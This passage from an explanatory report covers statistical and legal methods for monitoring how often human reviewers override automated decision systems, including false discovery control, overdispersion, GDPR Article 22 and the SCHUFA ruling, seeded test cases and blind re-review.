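They suggest controlling the false discovery rate instead, meaning the expected share of flags that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks the results from least to most probable and gives each a limit that depends on its rank. To keep the expected false share to 10% among 40 reviewers, the limit starts at 0.25% for the least probable result and rises by 0.25 percentage points with each rank. The office finds the last result in the ranking that is within its limit and flags that reviewer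 and everyone ranked before them.

Suppose the five least probable results have probabilities of 0.05%, 0.3%, 0.6%, 2% and 4%, and all the others are above 10%. The procedure flags three reviewers. The Bonferroni correction would flag one, and the original 5% rule would flag five.

One drawback is that a reviewer's limit depends on everyone else's results, which is hard to explain to the person being flagged. The English health regulator had this problem when monitoring up to 200,000 series of hospital data. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that keeping false positives below 10% usually led to a cut-off near 0.1%, so the regulator fixed it there. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter.

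An office can also respond differently to weak and strong signals. In the heart surgery audits that Pavlou and colleagues analysed, a result beyond the 5% level is an "alert", which auditors raise with the hospital. A result beyond the 0.2% level is an "alarm", which may lead to a review. With 40 reviewers, these levels would produce about two false alerts a month and one false alarm a year.

CUSUM charts also produce more false alarms when an office runs many of them. With a threshold of 4, the chart for a reviewer who handles 50 cases a month gives a false alarm less than once in six years, but an office running 40 of these charts would get one about every two months.

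### When rates vary more than chance predicts

The standard error formula assumes that every case has the same chance of an override and that one override does not make another more likely. Real caseloads often break the second assumption. If a software fault affects 20 similar claims in one week, reviewers may override all 20, and the chart will count one fault as 20 independent events. Differences in case mix that the adjustment misses also add variation. This extra variation, called overdispersion, makes the usual limits too narrow.

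Standard control limits can flag far too many periods, most obviously when caseloads are large. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups* lists 20 weeks of figures for NHS emergency departments, which saw about 280,000 patients a week. On average, they saw 95.3% within four hours. The standard limits are 95.2% and 95.4%, and 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside them, which is too many for the chart to help in deciding when to investigate.

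Laney, in *P-Charts and U-Charts Work (But Only Sometimes)*, proposes measuring the extra variation and widening the limits to match. For overrides, the steps are:

1. For each month, subtract the expected rate from the observed rate and divide by that month's standard error. This gives a z-score.
2. Find the difference between each z-score and the one before, ignoring minus signs.
3. Average these differences and divide by 1.128, a constant that converts them into a standard deviation.
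4. Multiply the distance from the centre line to each limit by the result.

If chance explains all the variation, the multiplier is about 1 and the limits stay the same. For the emergency departments it is about 10.6, which widens the limits to 94.0% and 96.6%, and all 20 weeks fall inside them. Laney's method calculates the multiplier from differences between neighbouring periods, so a slow decline over many months has little effect on it and can still produce a signal.

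For comparisons between teams, Spiegelhalter and colleagues estimate the extra variation from the spread of the teams' z-scores. An analyst squares each team's z-score, averages the squares to get an overdispersion factor, and multiplies the standard error by the square root of that factor. Teams with genuine problems would inflate the factor and become harder to detect, so the analyst first limits the most extreme z-scores, which is called Winsorising. For example, the analyst might replace the highest tenth of scores with the score at the 90th percentile and the lowest tenth with the score at the 10th.

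The correction can change the results substantially. In Pavlou and colleagues' data on heart surgery deaths at 41 hospitals, the factor was 4.39, so the corrected limits were about twice as wide. Several hospitals were outliers before the correction, but only two were afterwards, one with more deaths than expected and one with fewer.

Multiplying every team's limits by the same number can make them far too wide for small teams. An alternative is to assume that the teams' true rates differ slightly, with a standard deviation of τ, and to use

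limits = p ± 3√(standard error² + τ²)

Suppose a team with 40,000 cases needs limits about three times as wide as the standard ones. Tripling them gives 6.8% and 9.2%, and setting τ to 0.4 percentage points gives almost the same result, 6.7% and 9.3%. For a team with 400 cases, however, tripling leaves no lower limit and an upper limit of 20%, while the same τ gives 3.8% and 12.2%, close to the standard limits. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found that using τ usually fits better and generally recommend it. Tripling would make sense if similar cases arrived in batches everywhere, because batches would affect small teams as well.

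Both methods treat the extra variation as normal, which it may not be. *Using funnel plots in public health surveillance* argues that analysts should first look for missing factors that explain the differences, and use statistical correction only as a last resort. If some teams override more because they handle more self-employed claimants, accounting for employment type in the expected rate is better than widening the limits for every team.

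Wide limits can also hide lasting differences. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* (Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues, 2026) covers 88 Dutch intensive care units over 11 years. When the analysis included only years in which a unit's death rate was within the narrower 95% limits, the odds of death for similar patients were typically 13% higher in one of two randomly chosen units than in the other. Adding years that were acceptable only under wider limits, which included a correction for overdispersion, raised the figure to 20%. Some units were on the high side year after year. The researchers caution that this does not prove poor care, but it does justify a closer look.

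An override monitor can miss a sustained shift in the same way. A team that overrides 6% of decisions every month will rarely trigger a signal on a monthly chart, but a long run of such months would be unlikely if its true rate were 8%. For a team with that rate and 400 cases a month, the chance of fewer than 32 overrides in each of eight consecutive months is about one in 400. An office can add a rule to detect runs like this, or use a CUSUM.

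### Statistical limits and fixed percentages

A fixed limit is a single percentage that applies whatever the number of cases, such as the maximum that a European bank sets for each of its credit risk models. It is easy to explain, and staff can check it without a statistician. With small caseloads, however, breaches are mostly due to chance. A reviewer with 50 cases a month and a true override rate of 8% will exceed a 10% ceiling in 21% of months and fall below a 5% floor in 23%. A statistical limit is better for individual reviewers and small teams, and for comparing teams of different sizes.

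With very large caseloads, a fixed limit is often better than a statistical one. At 40,000 cases a month, a rise from 8% to 8.5% is outside the standard statistical limits, but few organisations would want to investigate it. A fixed limit is also often better when policy rather than chance determines the rate, as a rule on firearms might in a detention centre. Spiegelhalter and colleagues say that in extreme cases it may be better to drop statistical methods and use thresholds set by outside judgement.

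A fixed limit is also necessary when a certain rate would be unacceptable regardless of the usual rate. One example is the minimum override rate calculated from the system's error rate and the lowest acceptable detection rate.

An organisation can set a fixed limit and allow for chance around it. The English regulator did this with its MRSA targets. It counted a trust as underachieving only if its cases were more than one standard deviation above the target, and as failing only if they were more than three above. For a team with 400 cases and a minimum override rate of 5%, one standard deviation is 1.1 percentage points, so the team would fall short only if it overrode fewer than 3.9% of them.

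Spiegelhalter and colleagues acknowledge that such allowances can look lenient, and that most organisations could appear to meet a target while the national figure barely improved. The office should therefore also test the combined rate. If 20 teams with 400 cases each all override 4%, every team is within its allowance. But for their combined 8,000 cases, the limit three standard errors below the 5% floor is 4.3%, so the combined rate of 4% is a clear signal.

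## Deciding which deviations are material

An organisation needs criteria for investigating that take account of harm as well as chance, and it should write them down before it sees the figures. At a benefits agency with 40,000 cases a month, a rise in the override rate from 8% to 8.5% is almost certainly real but may be too small to investigate. A detention centre with 20 cases can have good reason to investigate after one decision.

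The ICO's *Human review*, part of the UK regulator's audit toolkit, expects organisations to document the error rates they will tolerate and to report test results to senior management. It gives no figures, so each organisation has to choose its own.

### Judging how much a deviation matters

The size of a deviation is easier to judge in decisions than in percentage points. Suppose a team with 400 cases a month sees its override rate fall from 8% to 4%, or 16 fewer overrides a month. If 77.5% of those would have been corrections, as at the benefits office's launch, the team now leaves about 12 more errors uncorrected each month and wrongly overrides about four fewer correct recommendations. That is a net increase of about nine wrong decisions a month (12.4 minus 3.6).

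Materiality also depends on how much harm each wrong decision does. Nine families left without any income need help far more urgently than nine claimants who each receive £40 one week late. Reversibility matters too, because an agency can repay a claimant but nobody can give back nine days spent in custody. Some decisions can be reversed only for a while, such as a refused tenancy before the landlord lets the flat to someone else. The EDPS warns that when reviewers check a sample of decisions that have already taken effect, the harm may be done before anyone finds it. A monthly chart has the same weakness, so an organisation that makes irreversible decisions needs faster checks and a lower threshold for acting.

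A small deviation is more serious if it persists. Nine extra errors in one month might be due to holiday cover, but at that rate there would be more than 100 in a year. A grave error is serious even if it happens only once.

Changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the total. Suppose an office expects 16 upward and 16 downward overrides in 400 cases, and one month it records 28 and 4. The total is still 32, but each figure is just outside its own statistical limits, and the reviewers have become much harsher. The organisation should judge each direction separately and give more weight to the one that does more harm.

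It also matters whether the change is spread across the office or comes from one person. If one reviewer accounts for all 16 missing overrides, the cause may be easier to correct, but some of that reviewer's past decisions may need to be reopened. In its toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to have a way to re-review or overturn decisions in such cases, and gives "one rogue human reviewer" as an example.

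Other measures can help explain a change in the override rate. If overrides fall, reviewers spend half as long on each case and more appeals succeed, the reviewers have probably become less careful. If overrides fall after a software update while review times stay the same and fewer appeals succeed, the system has probably improved. These measures are not fully independent, since a backlog can both shorten reviews and delay the appeals that would expose mistakes. An increase in successful appeals deserves attention even when the override rate is steady, because the system may be making more errors while less careful reviewers miss more of them.

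### Differences between affected groups

Two groups can have the same override rate but receive very different treatment. In this invented example, a lender's staff can approve applicants who score below a cut-off and decline those who score above it.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 600 |
| Scored below the cut-off | 500 | 300 |
| Approved despite a low score | 50 (10%) | 12 (4%) |
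| Scored above the cut-off | 500 | 300 |
| Declined despite a high score | 20 (4%) | 30 (10%) |
| All overrides | 70 (7%) | 42 (7%) |

Staff override 7% of recommendations in each group, but most overrides in group A turn a refusal into a loan, while most in group B turn a loan into a refusal. For each type of override, the two groups' rates differ by six percentage points. That is more than three standard errors, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

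The gap could still have an innocent cause, for example if group A's low scorers are mostly just below the cut-off, where an approval is easier to justify. The lender should compare applicants with similar scores and check the reasons staff gave. If the gap remains, it is material even though the overall rates are identical. If it disappears, staff are probably treating applicants with similar scores alike, but the score itself may still be unfair to group B, and override rates cannot rule that out.

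A biased system will not necessarily cause a visible rise in overrides. The EDPS describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre showed 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending recommendations from either a system designed to reduce bias or one without that design. The researchers found no tendency to follow the fair recommendations more than the unfair ones, and participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The experiment compared systems rather than override rates for different groups of applicants, but it is a good reason not to treat a normal override rate as evidence that a system is fair.

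Small groups need a different approach. If a group has 30 cases a month and an expected override rate of 8%, it will have no overrides in about one month in 12 by chance alone. Waiting for a statistical signal could take a long time, and the system may work worst for that group. A manager can read all 30 files instead. The organisation should also include enough cases from each group in its regular audits, since a random sample of 100 might contain only two or three from a small group.

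### A three-level scheme

An organisation can sort deviations into three levels. The thresholds below would suit a benefits office with about 400 cases a month and an expected override rate of 8%.

| Level | Triggers from the figures | Triggers that need no statistics | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | One signal, with little estimated harm that the office can undo | Reviewers begin to give a new reason for overrides | Record it and check again next month |
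| Review | A second signal within six months, a run of eight low months, or an unexplained gap between groups | One reviewer makes no overrides in three months, or the same fault appears in five cases in a week | Within two weeks, a manager reads about 30 cases, both accepted and overridden |
| Investigate | A review finds many more errors than expected, or other measures suggest continuing serious harm | One wrong decision causes serious or lasting harm, the whole office makes no overrides in a month, or a manager tells staff not to override | Someone outside the team investigates and can suspend the system |

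Staff can apply the triggers in the third column without calculations, but someone should calculate the time limits when setting up the scheme. A reviewer with 50 cases a month handles 150 in three months. If the expected override rate is 8%, the chance of no overrides in 150 cases is about four in a million. If the expected rate is 1%, the chance is 22%, so a rule that flags reviewers with no overrides in three months would flag many careful ones. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would take about 690 cases, or 14 months' work.

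A single serious error is a reason to investigate because the same fault may be affecting other people. If no one else is affected, the investigation can be short. The error alone does not show that reviewers are careless. At launch, the benefits office's reviewers missed 38% of the system's mistakes, and some of those were bound to be serious.

The office should act on the highest level that any trigger reaches, rather than use a points system that averages the criteria. A wrongful detention might score five out of five for harm but one each for size, persistence and concentration, and the average of two would make it look minor.

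Having a middle level keeps the workload manageable. Law students checking debt judgments in Los Angeles needed 14 minutes a case, and at that rate reading 30 files takes seven hours. A full investigation takes far longer, and suspending the system delays everyone's case. The ICO's toolkit suggests agreeing in advance on a fallback, such as manual or partly manual processing, and on how long it will last while developers fix the fault. An office could limit the fallback to the type of case affected.

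### Three deviations compared

The large benefits agency's rise from 8% to 8.5% means 200 more overrides a month. Suppose the rise is similar in every team and in both directions, and the monthly audit finds that precision is still 77.5%. The extra overrides would correct 155 decisions and make 45 wrong, so decisions would improve overall and the agency should only note the change. If the audit instead found that most of the new overrides were mistakes, the same half-point rise would add more than 100 wrong decisions a month and justify an investigation.

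In a small detention centre, staff normally override two of the 20 recommendations to detain they receive each month. One month they override none, which would happen 12% of the time by chance. But one of those 20 youths spent nine days in custody because the system had counted the conviction of someone with the same name. The worker's screen showed the date of birth on the conviction record, which didn't match his. The centre should investigate at once, because the error did lasting harm and other youths may have someone else's convictions on their files.

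The third case is a benefits team that handles 400 cases a month and has overridden 6% of them for eight months. No single month was outside the statistical limits, but the run of low months triggers a review. The team has made 64 fewer overrides than expected, which at the launch precision means about 35 more wrong decisions. Average review time has also fallen from nine minutes to five. A manager reads 30 accepted cases and finds five wrong decisions, when she would expect one. The office now has enough evidence to investigate.

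### When a near-zero rate changes the legal position

If reviewers almost never override a system, the law may treat its recommendations as the real decisions. Article 22(1) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

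EU regulators have long said that adding a person to the process is not enough to avoid Article 22. The main guidance is *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) from the Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body on data protection. According to *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, a summary by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, human oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The ICO summed up the same position in 2019, adding that reviewers should not "routinely" apply the automated recommendation.

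The EDPS cites police in Durham, England, who began using an algorithm in 2017 to grade suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the algorithm, which some researchers call "quasi-automation". The EDPS recommends that organisations presume a process is automated when staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations. This is advice on good practice, and the briefing does not offer a legal interpretation.

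### The SCHUFA judgment

The EU Court of Justice considered a similar question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but said that the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

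The court applied three conditions: there must be a decision, based solely on automated processing, with a legal or similarly significant effect. It held that "decision" was broad enough to include calculating a credit score. No one disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. On the third condition, the court relied on a German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Because the score played a determining role, producing it was itself an automated decision, even though another company chose whether to lend.

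The court also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant meaningful information about the logic behind her score. The bank generally could not provide that information, because it does not have it.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, notes that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks use it. An override log is evidence of how a bank uses a score. It could show that the bank gives the score little weight, or that a low score almost always leads to a refusal.

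The relevant rate for judging whether a score counts as a decision is the share of unfavourable recommendations that staff overturn, not the overall override rate. Suppose a bank approves four of 400 applicants with low scores and declines 96 of 600 with high scores. Its staff override 10% of all recommendations but only 1% of the unfavourable ones. The court did not say how low the rate for unfavourable recommendations must be before a score counts as a decision.

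It is less clear how the judgment applies when one organisation both runs the system and makes the decision, because part of the reasoning depends on two companies being involved, only one of which can explain the score. With a single organisation, regulators are more likely to ask whether the reviewer's involvement was real.

An organisation that wrongly believes people are making its decisions may have no legal basis for automating them. It may also have failed to give those affected the information that Article 22 decisions require, or a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. If reviewers almost never override unfavourable recommendations, the organisation should therefore at least carry out a review involving its data protection officer, even if nobody has found a wrong decision.

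Article 22 may change. According to *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights group EDRi, the European Commission proposed weakening it in a separate digital omnibus on data rules, but a draft compromise between member states dropped that change.

### The UK test

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. According to Leiu (2026), in *Automated decision-making*, the changes took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act, uses the same test but covers only decisions with adverse effects.

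The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from 31 March, explains what meaningful involvement requires. Reviewers should:

- assess the decision at a point where they can still affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have the training to understand how the system works and where it fails
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

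The ICO expects reviewers to apply these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. If an office reviews 10% of its cases and lets the rest take effect automatically, the other 90% are solely automated, however high the override rate is among the reviewed cases. Even where a person handles every case, an override rate of 8% does not show that anyone properly considered the other 92%.

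Designing the system or typing in the data does not count as involvement in the decision. The ICO also tells organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling, because reviewers may find it hard to explain or challenge a complex profile. Organisations should also record how the person was involved, it says. Its example of meaningful involvement is a manager who reviews an employee's clocking-in data before deciding whether to issue a warning for lateness. The manager's involvement can be meaningful even if they agree with the system.

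The consequences of failing the test are now less severe in the UK than in the EU. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO as saying that the new rules replace "a prohibition with exceptions" with "a right of challenge with safeguards". An organisation can usually make solely automated decisions if it tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions apply to special category data, such as health information. But an organisation that has mistaken token reviews for real ones may still be breaking the law, because it probably has not put the required safeguards in place.

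The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. The guidance may change before it is final. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in 2026, and the ICO must then produce a statutory code of practice.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems whether or not their decisions are solely automated, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR applies when a person has no real part in a decision. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises the AI Act's two main provisions on oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Article 26 requires the organisation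 using the system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

Neither article sets a minimum or maximum override rate. Both require that staff be able to override, so a very low or high rate does not by itself show whether an organisation complies. Similarly, according to Bauer, under the European Commission's draft guidelines adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk category if that person cannot in fact overturn its output.

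Bauer argues that a regulator cannot easily verify whether reviewers can notice a wrong output. An inspector can see that an organisation has appointed and trained them, but this is weak evidence that they will notice one. He cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, so he has a commercial interest in the problem, but the trial supports his point that qualified people can follow wrong advice. Override records could give inspectors some of the missing evidence if organisations can show what override rate they expected and why.

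These duties, like the Act's logging rules, apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies, so an organisation with a near-zero override rate cannot wait until then to address that rate.

### Whether a low rate shows a lack of judgement

Defenders of a low override rate can reasonably argue that reviewers should seldom override an accurate system, and that pressing them to override more often could make decisions worse.

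A low override rate is stronger evidence of a problem when careful reviewers would override more often. The table shows how often a careful reviewer would override no decisions by chance.

| Expected rate with careful review | No overrides in 50 cases | No overrides in 300 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.5% | Almost never |
| 1% | 61% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 74% |

If careful reviewers are expected to override 8% of decisions, a reviewer with no overrides in 300 cases is almost certainly not checking properly. If the expected rate is 0.1%, most careful reviewers would also have no overrides in 300 cases, so that record is almost no evidence of a problem.

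The defence therefore depends on an independent estimate of the system's accuracy. Organisations sometimes measure accuracy by comparing recommendations with final decisions, but this is circular. If reviewers accept everything, the system will appear to be 100% accurate. A blind re-review of accepted cases avoids this.

A very accurate system can still leave an organisation with a legal problem, because Article 22 contains no exception for accuracy. If a reviewer approves 1,000 refusals without opening the files, the decisions may be solely automated even if 999 of them are right. But a reviewer who studies every file and agrees each time has been meaningfully involved. Under the ICO's 2019 advice, as reported by Data Protection Report, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show a genuine assessment. A low override rate is evidence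 of routine agreement, but it does not show whether the reviewers made a genuine assessment.

The better a system is, the harder it is to show that a person's agreement with it means anything. The EDPS quotes a 1983 paper in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask a person to check that the machine is working. If reviewers cannot tell the system's rare mistakes from its correct recommendations, giving them more time will not help much. An organisation in that position may do better to treat the decisions as automated and provide the safeguards the law requires. The ICO accepts this approach in the UK. In the EU, the organisation would first need to show that an Article 22 exception applies.

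## Testing whether reviewers who rarely override are checking

Asking reviewers who rarely override whether they are checking does not reliably show whether they are. In the knee-scan trial that Bauer cites, 40 clinicians each diagnosed 200 scans with and without an AI system's advice, and wrong advice turned 132 correct diagnoses into mistakes. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all denied that the system had misled them. Seeded test cases, blind re-review and review times give better evidence, though each can also mislead.

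### Seeded test cases

The organisation knows that the recommendation in each seeded test case is wrong, so the share that reviewers override estimates the detection rate.

Airports have long tested baggage screeners like this. Software inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. A screener who reports the object learns at once that it was fictional, and the software records a miss if the screener lets the bag through. An office can adapt the method:

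1. Someone outside the team takes a closed case with a settled answer and changes the recommendation to reproduce a mistake that the system really makes.
2. The case joins the queue at a random time, looking like any other.
3. The reviewer decides it in the normal way.
4. Software stops the decision before it takes effect and records whether the reviewer caught the mistake.
5. An analyst leaves the case out of the override rate and adds it to the detection rate.

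If reviewers catch 18 of 30 seeded cases, the estimated detection rate is 60%. Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval that works for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√[p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²]) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.6, n is 30 and z is 1.96, so the interval is (0.664 ± 0.187) ÷ 1.128, or roughly 42% to 75%. A result of 18 out of 30 is consistent with the benefits office's detection rate at launch, 62%, but also with a rate of 50%. It would be very unlikely at the office's later rate of 32%.

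| Seeded cases | Caught | 95% interval for the detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 31% to 83% |
| 30 | 18 | 42% to 75% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 400 | 240 | 55% to 65% |

If one case in 50 is seeded, a team with 400 cases a month would take about four months to collect 30 results. A reviewer with 50 cases a month would take two and a half years, so the test suits teams better than individuals. A run of misses can still be evidence about one reviewer, because someone who normally catches 62% of mistakes has only a 0.8% chance of missing five seeded cases in a row.

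These intervals assume that the cases are independent. If the 30 cases repeat three faults ten times each, a reviewer who knows one of the faults will catch all ten examples of it, and the office learns little more than it would from three cases.

The result also depends on which mistakes the office chooses. Reviewers who catch a claimant's age listed as 140 may still overlook a missing month of income. The best test cases come from mistakes that audits and appeals have already uncovered. Some should involve unfair treatment, because the recruiters and lenders in the EU Joint Research Centre's experiment were no more inclined to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones. An office could seed two files that are identical except for the applicant's sex or ethnicity, attach a harsher recommendation to one, and give them to different reviewers.

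A reviewer who rejected every recommendation would get a perfect score, so the office needs to check override precision as well.

### Keeping the tests safe and secret

A seeded decision must never take effect. If the cases use closed files or invented people, no live applicant is waiting for the answer, but a letter or payment could still go out if the software fails to stop it. Someone should therefore keep a list of the seeded cases and check it each day against the decisions that have left the office. The organisation should also keep these cases out of the data used to retrain the system. In a detention centre, where one slip could lock up a child, staff should do the test as a separate exercise with no connection to live placements. This makes the test less realistic, since staff will know it is a test.

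Reviewers may learn to recognise seeded cases. An invented claimant may have no correspondence on file, or many of the staff may remember a reused case. Copies of real closed files are harder to spot if nobody at the office has worked on them, but data protection law must allow their use. The office should stop using a case once a team has seen it. Telling reviewers the result immediately, as airports do, helps them learn but also lets them warn their colleagues. Waiting until the end of the month keeps the test cases secret for longer.

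Comparing how long reviewers spend on seeded and real cases can help show whether they recognise the tests. If they spend nine minutes on seeded cases and five on similar real ones, the detection rate from the test probably overstates how often they catch real mistakes. Frequent tests also show reviewers more mistakes than the system makes, which may put them on their guard. If a system is wrong 2% of the time and another 2% of cases are seeded, reviewers see about twice as many mistakes as they otherwise would.

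Staff should know that the organisation runs tests, and roughly how it uses the results. A reviewer who fears punishment for a single miss may override whenever in doubt, which would raise both the detection rate and the false override rate.

### Experiments and accidents that work like seeded tests

The 2023 mammogram experiment was a laboratory version of a seeded test. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

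These are large effects, but they come from a simulated product with far more errors than most organisations would tolerate. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, used an even higher share, with at least one false AI finding in half of their 20 brain scans. Researchers need many errors because they have only a few hours of each doctor's time. If an office planted errors at these rates, its reviewers would soon realise they were being tested.

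A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to a seeded test in a real workplace. The county's child welfare hotline uses a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20, and staff decide whether to investigate. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool flags the call, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation. For a time, the tool received some incorrect data and showed staff the wrong scores.

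De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that staff saw with the scores they should have seen. Staff overrode a flag by not investigating the call. They overrode 34% of all flags and 43% of those the tool had raised by mistake, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the mistakes. Even that small difference is uncertain. A re-analysis with a somewhat smaller sample, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), had only 41 mistaken flags. With 41 cases, the 95% interval around 43% runs from 29% to 58%, which includes the 34% rate for all flags.

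Staff did much better when the displayed score understated a call's risk. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were usually sound, since the county offered services in more than half of the investigated calls that were scored too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Fogliato and colleagues point out that the fault did not affect families at random, so the families with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in ways that staff could hear on the phone. Staff may have been responding to those differences without suspecting the score. This makes no difference to the children, but it makes the county's results weaker evidence than a planned test would give.

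### Blind re-review of accepted cases

Seeded cases test whether reviewers catch planted mistakes. To find out how many real mistakes reviewers have let through, an office can use blind re-review. The office draws a random sample of accepted cases, removes any notes that reveal the recommendation or the first decision, and gives the files to an experienced colleague. If the two decisions differ, a panel decides which was right without knowing who or what made each one.

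The benefits office has 32 overrides and 368 acceptances a month. A year after launch, about 15 in 100 accepted decisions were wrong, which implies about 55 in all 368. If an audit of the 32 overrides finds that 26 corrected a wrong recommendation, then

detection rate = 26 ÷ (26 + 55) = 32%

The 95% interval for 15 in 100 runs from about 9% to 23%, which puts the detection rate between 23% and 43%. Re-reviewing more cases would narrow the range. If the system is very accurate, 100 cases may be too few to find any errors. When 1% of accepted decisions are wrong, a sample of 100 will contain no errors 37% of the time.

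Some disagreements will be ordinary differences of opinion, like those among the law students who checked debt judgments in Los Angeles. An office that counted every disagreement as a missed error could reach an alarming total even if nothing was wrong. Both reviewers may also reach the same wrong answer because the evidence is false, for example if the file contains someone else's income. The second reviewer may also lack information that the first one had, such as details from a phone call with the claimant.

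Having a colleague re-review a case cannot show whether the recommendation misled the first reviewer, who might have made the same mistake without it. The knee-scan trial could show this because every clinician read the same scans twice, at least 14 days apart, once with advice and once without. The system was wrong in about 9% of readings, and clinicians still reached the right diagnosis in two-thirds of those. When the system was wrong and clinicians had been right on their own, its advice led them to a wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

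Those misled answers are the 45.5% of mistakes that Bauer cites, but the advice had cut total mistakes from about 1,020 to 290. An office that reported only the 45.5% might withdraw a system that prevented far more mistakes than it caused. An office could use the trial's design on a small scale by asking reviewers to decide a few of their own old cases again with the recommendation hidden.

### Review time

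Review time is the easiest test to run because the software already records it. The office estimates the least time someone would need to open the file and read the essential documents, then counts the decisions that took less.

ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported that the insurer Cigna built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Company documents showed that doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Few of these reviews could have been careful, because the total time was only about 100 hours. Even if the doctors had spent no time on the other claims, they could have given two minutes each to only 3,000, or 1%.

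Cigna replied, according to The Hospitalist, that the technology verifies the coding on standard, low-cost procedures and speeds up payments to doctors. Checking a code against a list may need no medical judgement, but in that case the software is making the decision and the doctor's approval adds nothing. Appeals would not reliably expose the mistakes either, because customers appealed only about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials that US health insurers issued in 2021, according to federal data cited by PBS.

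Review times above the minimum are much weaker evidence of whether someone is checking. In the knee-scan trial, the average time per scan fell from 14.0 to 9.4 seconds when clinicians had the system's advice, and their accuracy rose from 87% to 96%. Clinicians without sports medicine training almost halved their time and improved the most. A manager who saw only the times might have concluded that these clinicians had stopped examining the scans.

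Short reviews can also reflect easy cases. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied recordings of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams discussed 207 reports of child maltreatment. Discussions took about 12 minutes on average and ranged from one minute to 40. The few that took less than five minutes were about clear cases, such as one where the family had no history with the authorities and the allegation fell well short of the threshold for action.

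Reviewers who read the files will usually spend longer on the complicated ones. A reviewer who takes 40 seconds over every case, whether it has one source of income or six, deserves a closer look even if 40 seconds is above the minimum. Managers should not turn the minimum into a target, because a reviewer can meet it by leaving the file open and doing something else.

### Reading the results together

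Seeded tests and blind re-review can give different answers, and the combination helps to explain a low override rate.

| Seeded mistakes caught | Wrong decisions among accepted cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most | Few | The system is accurate and reviewers are checking it |
| Few | Few | Reviewers miss most mistakes, but the system makes very few |
| Most | Many | The seeded mistakes are too easy, or reviewers recognise the tests |
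| Few | Many | Reviewers are letting through mistakes that affect people |

An office that catches few seeded mistakes but makes few wrong decisions is easy to overlook because nobody is being harmed yet. Its good results depend entirely on the automated system, and if a software update introduced a fault, the override rate would barely change. Review times can help show why reviewers miss the mistakes. Reviewers who spend ten seconds on a file that takes three minutes to read are not checking it, while those who spend ten minutes and still miss most of the seeded mistakes probably lack the information or training to see them.

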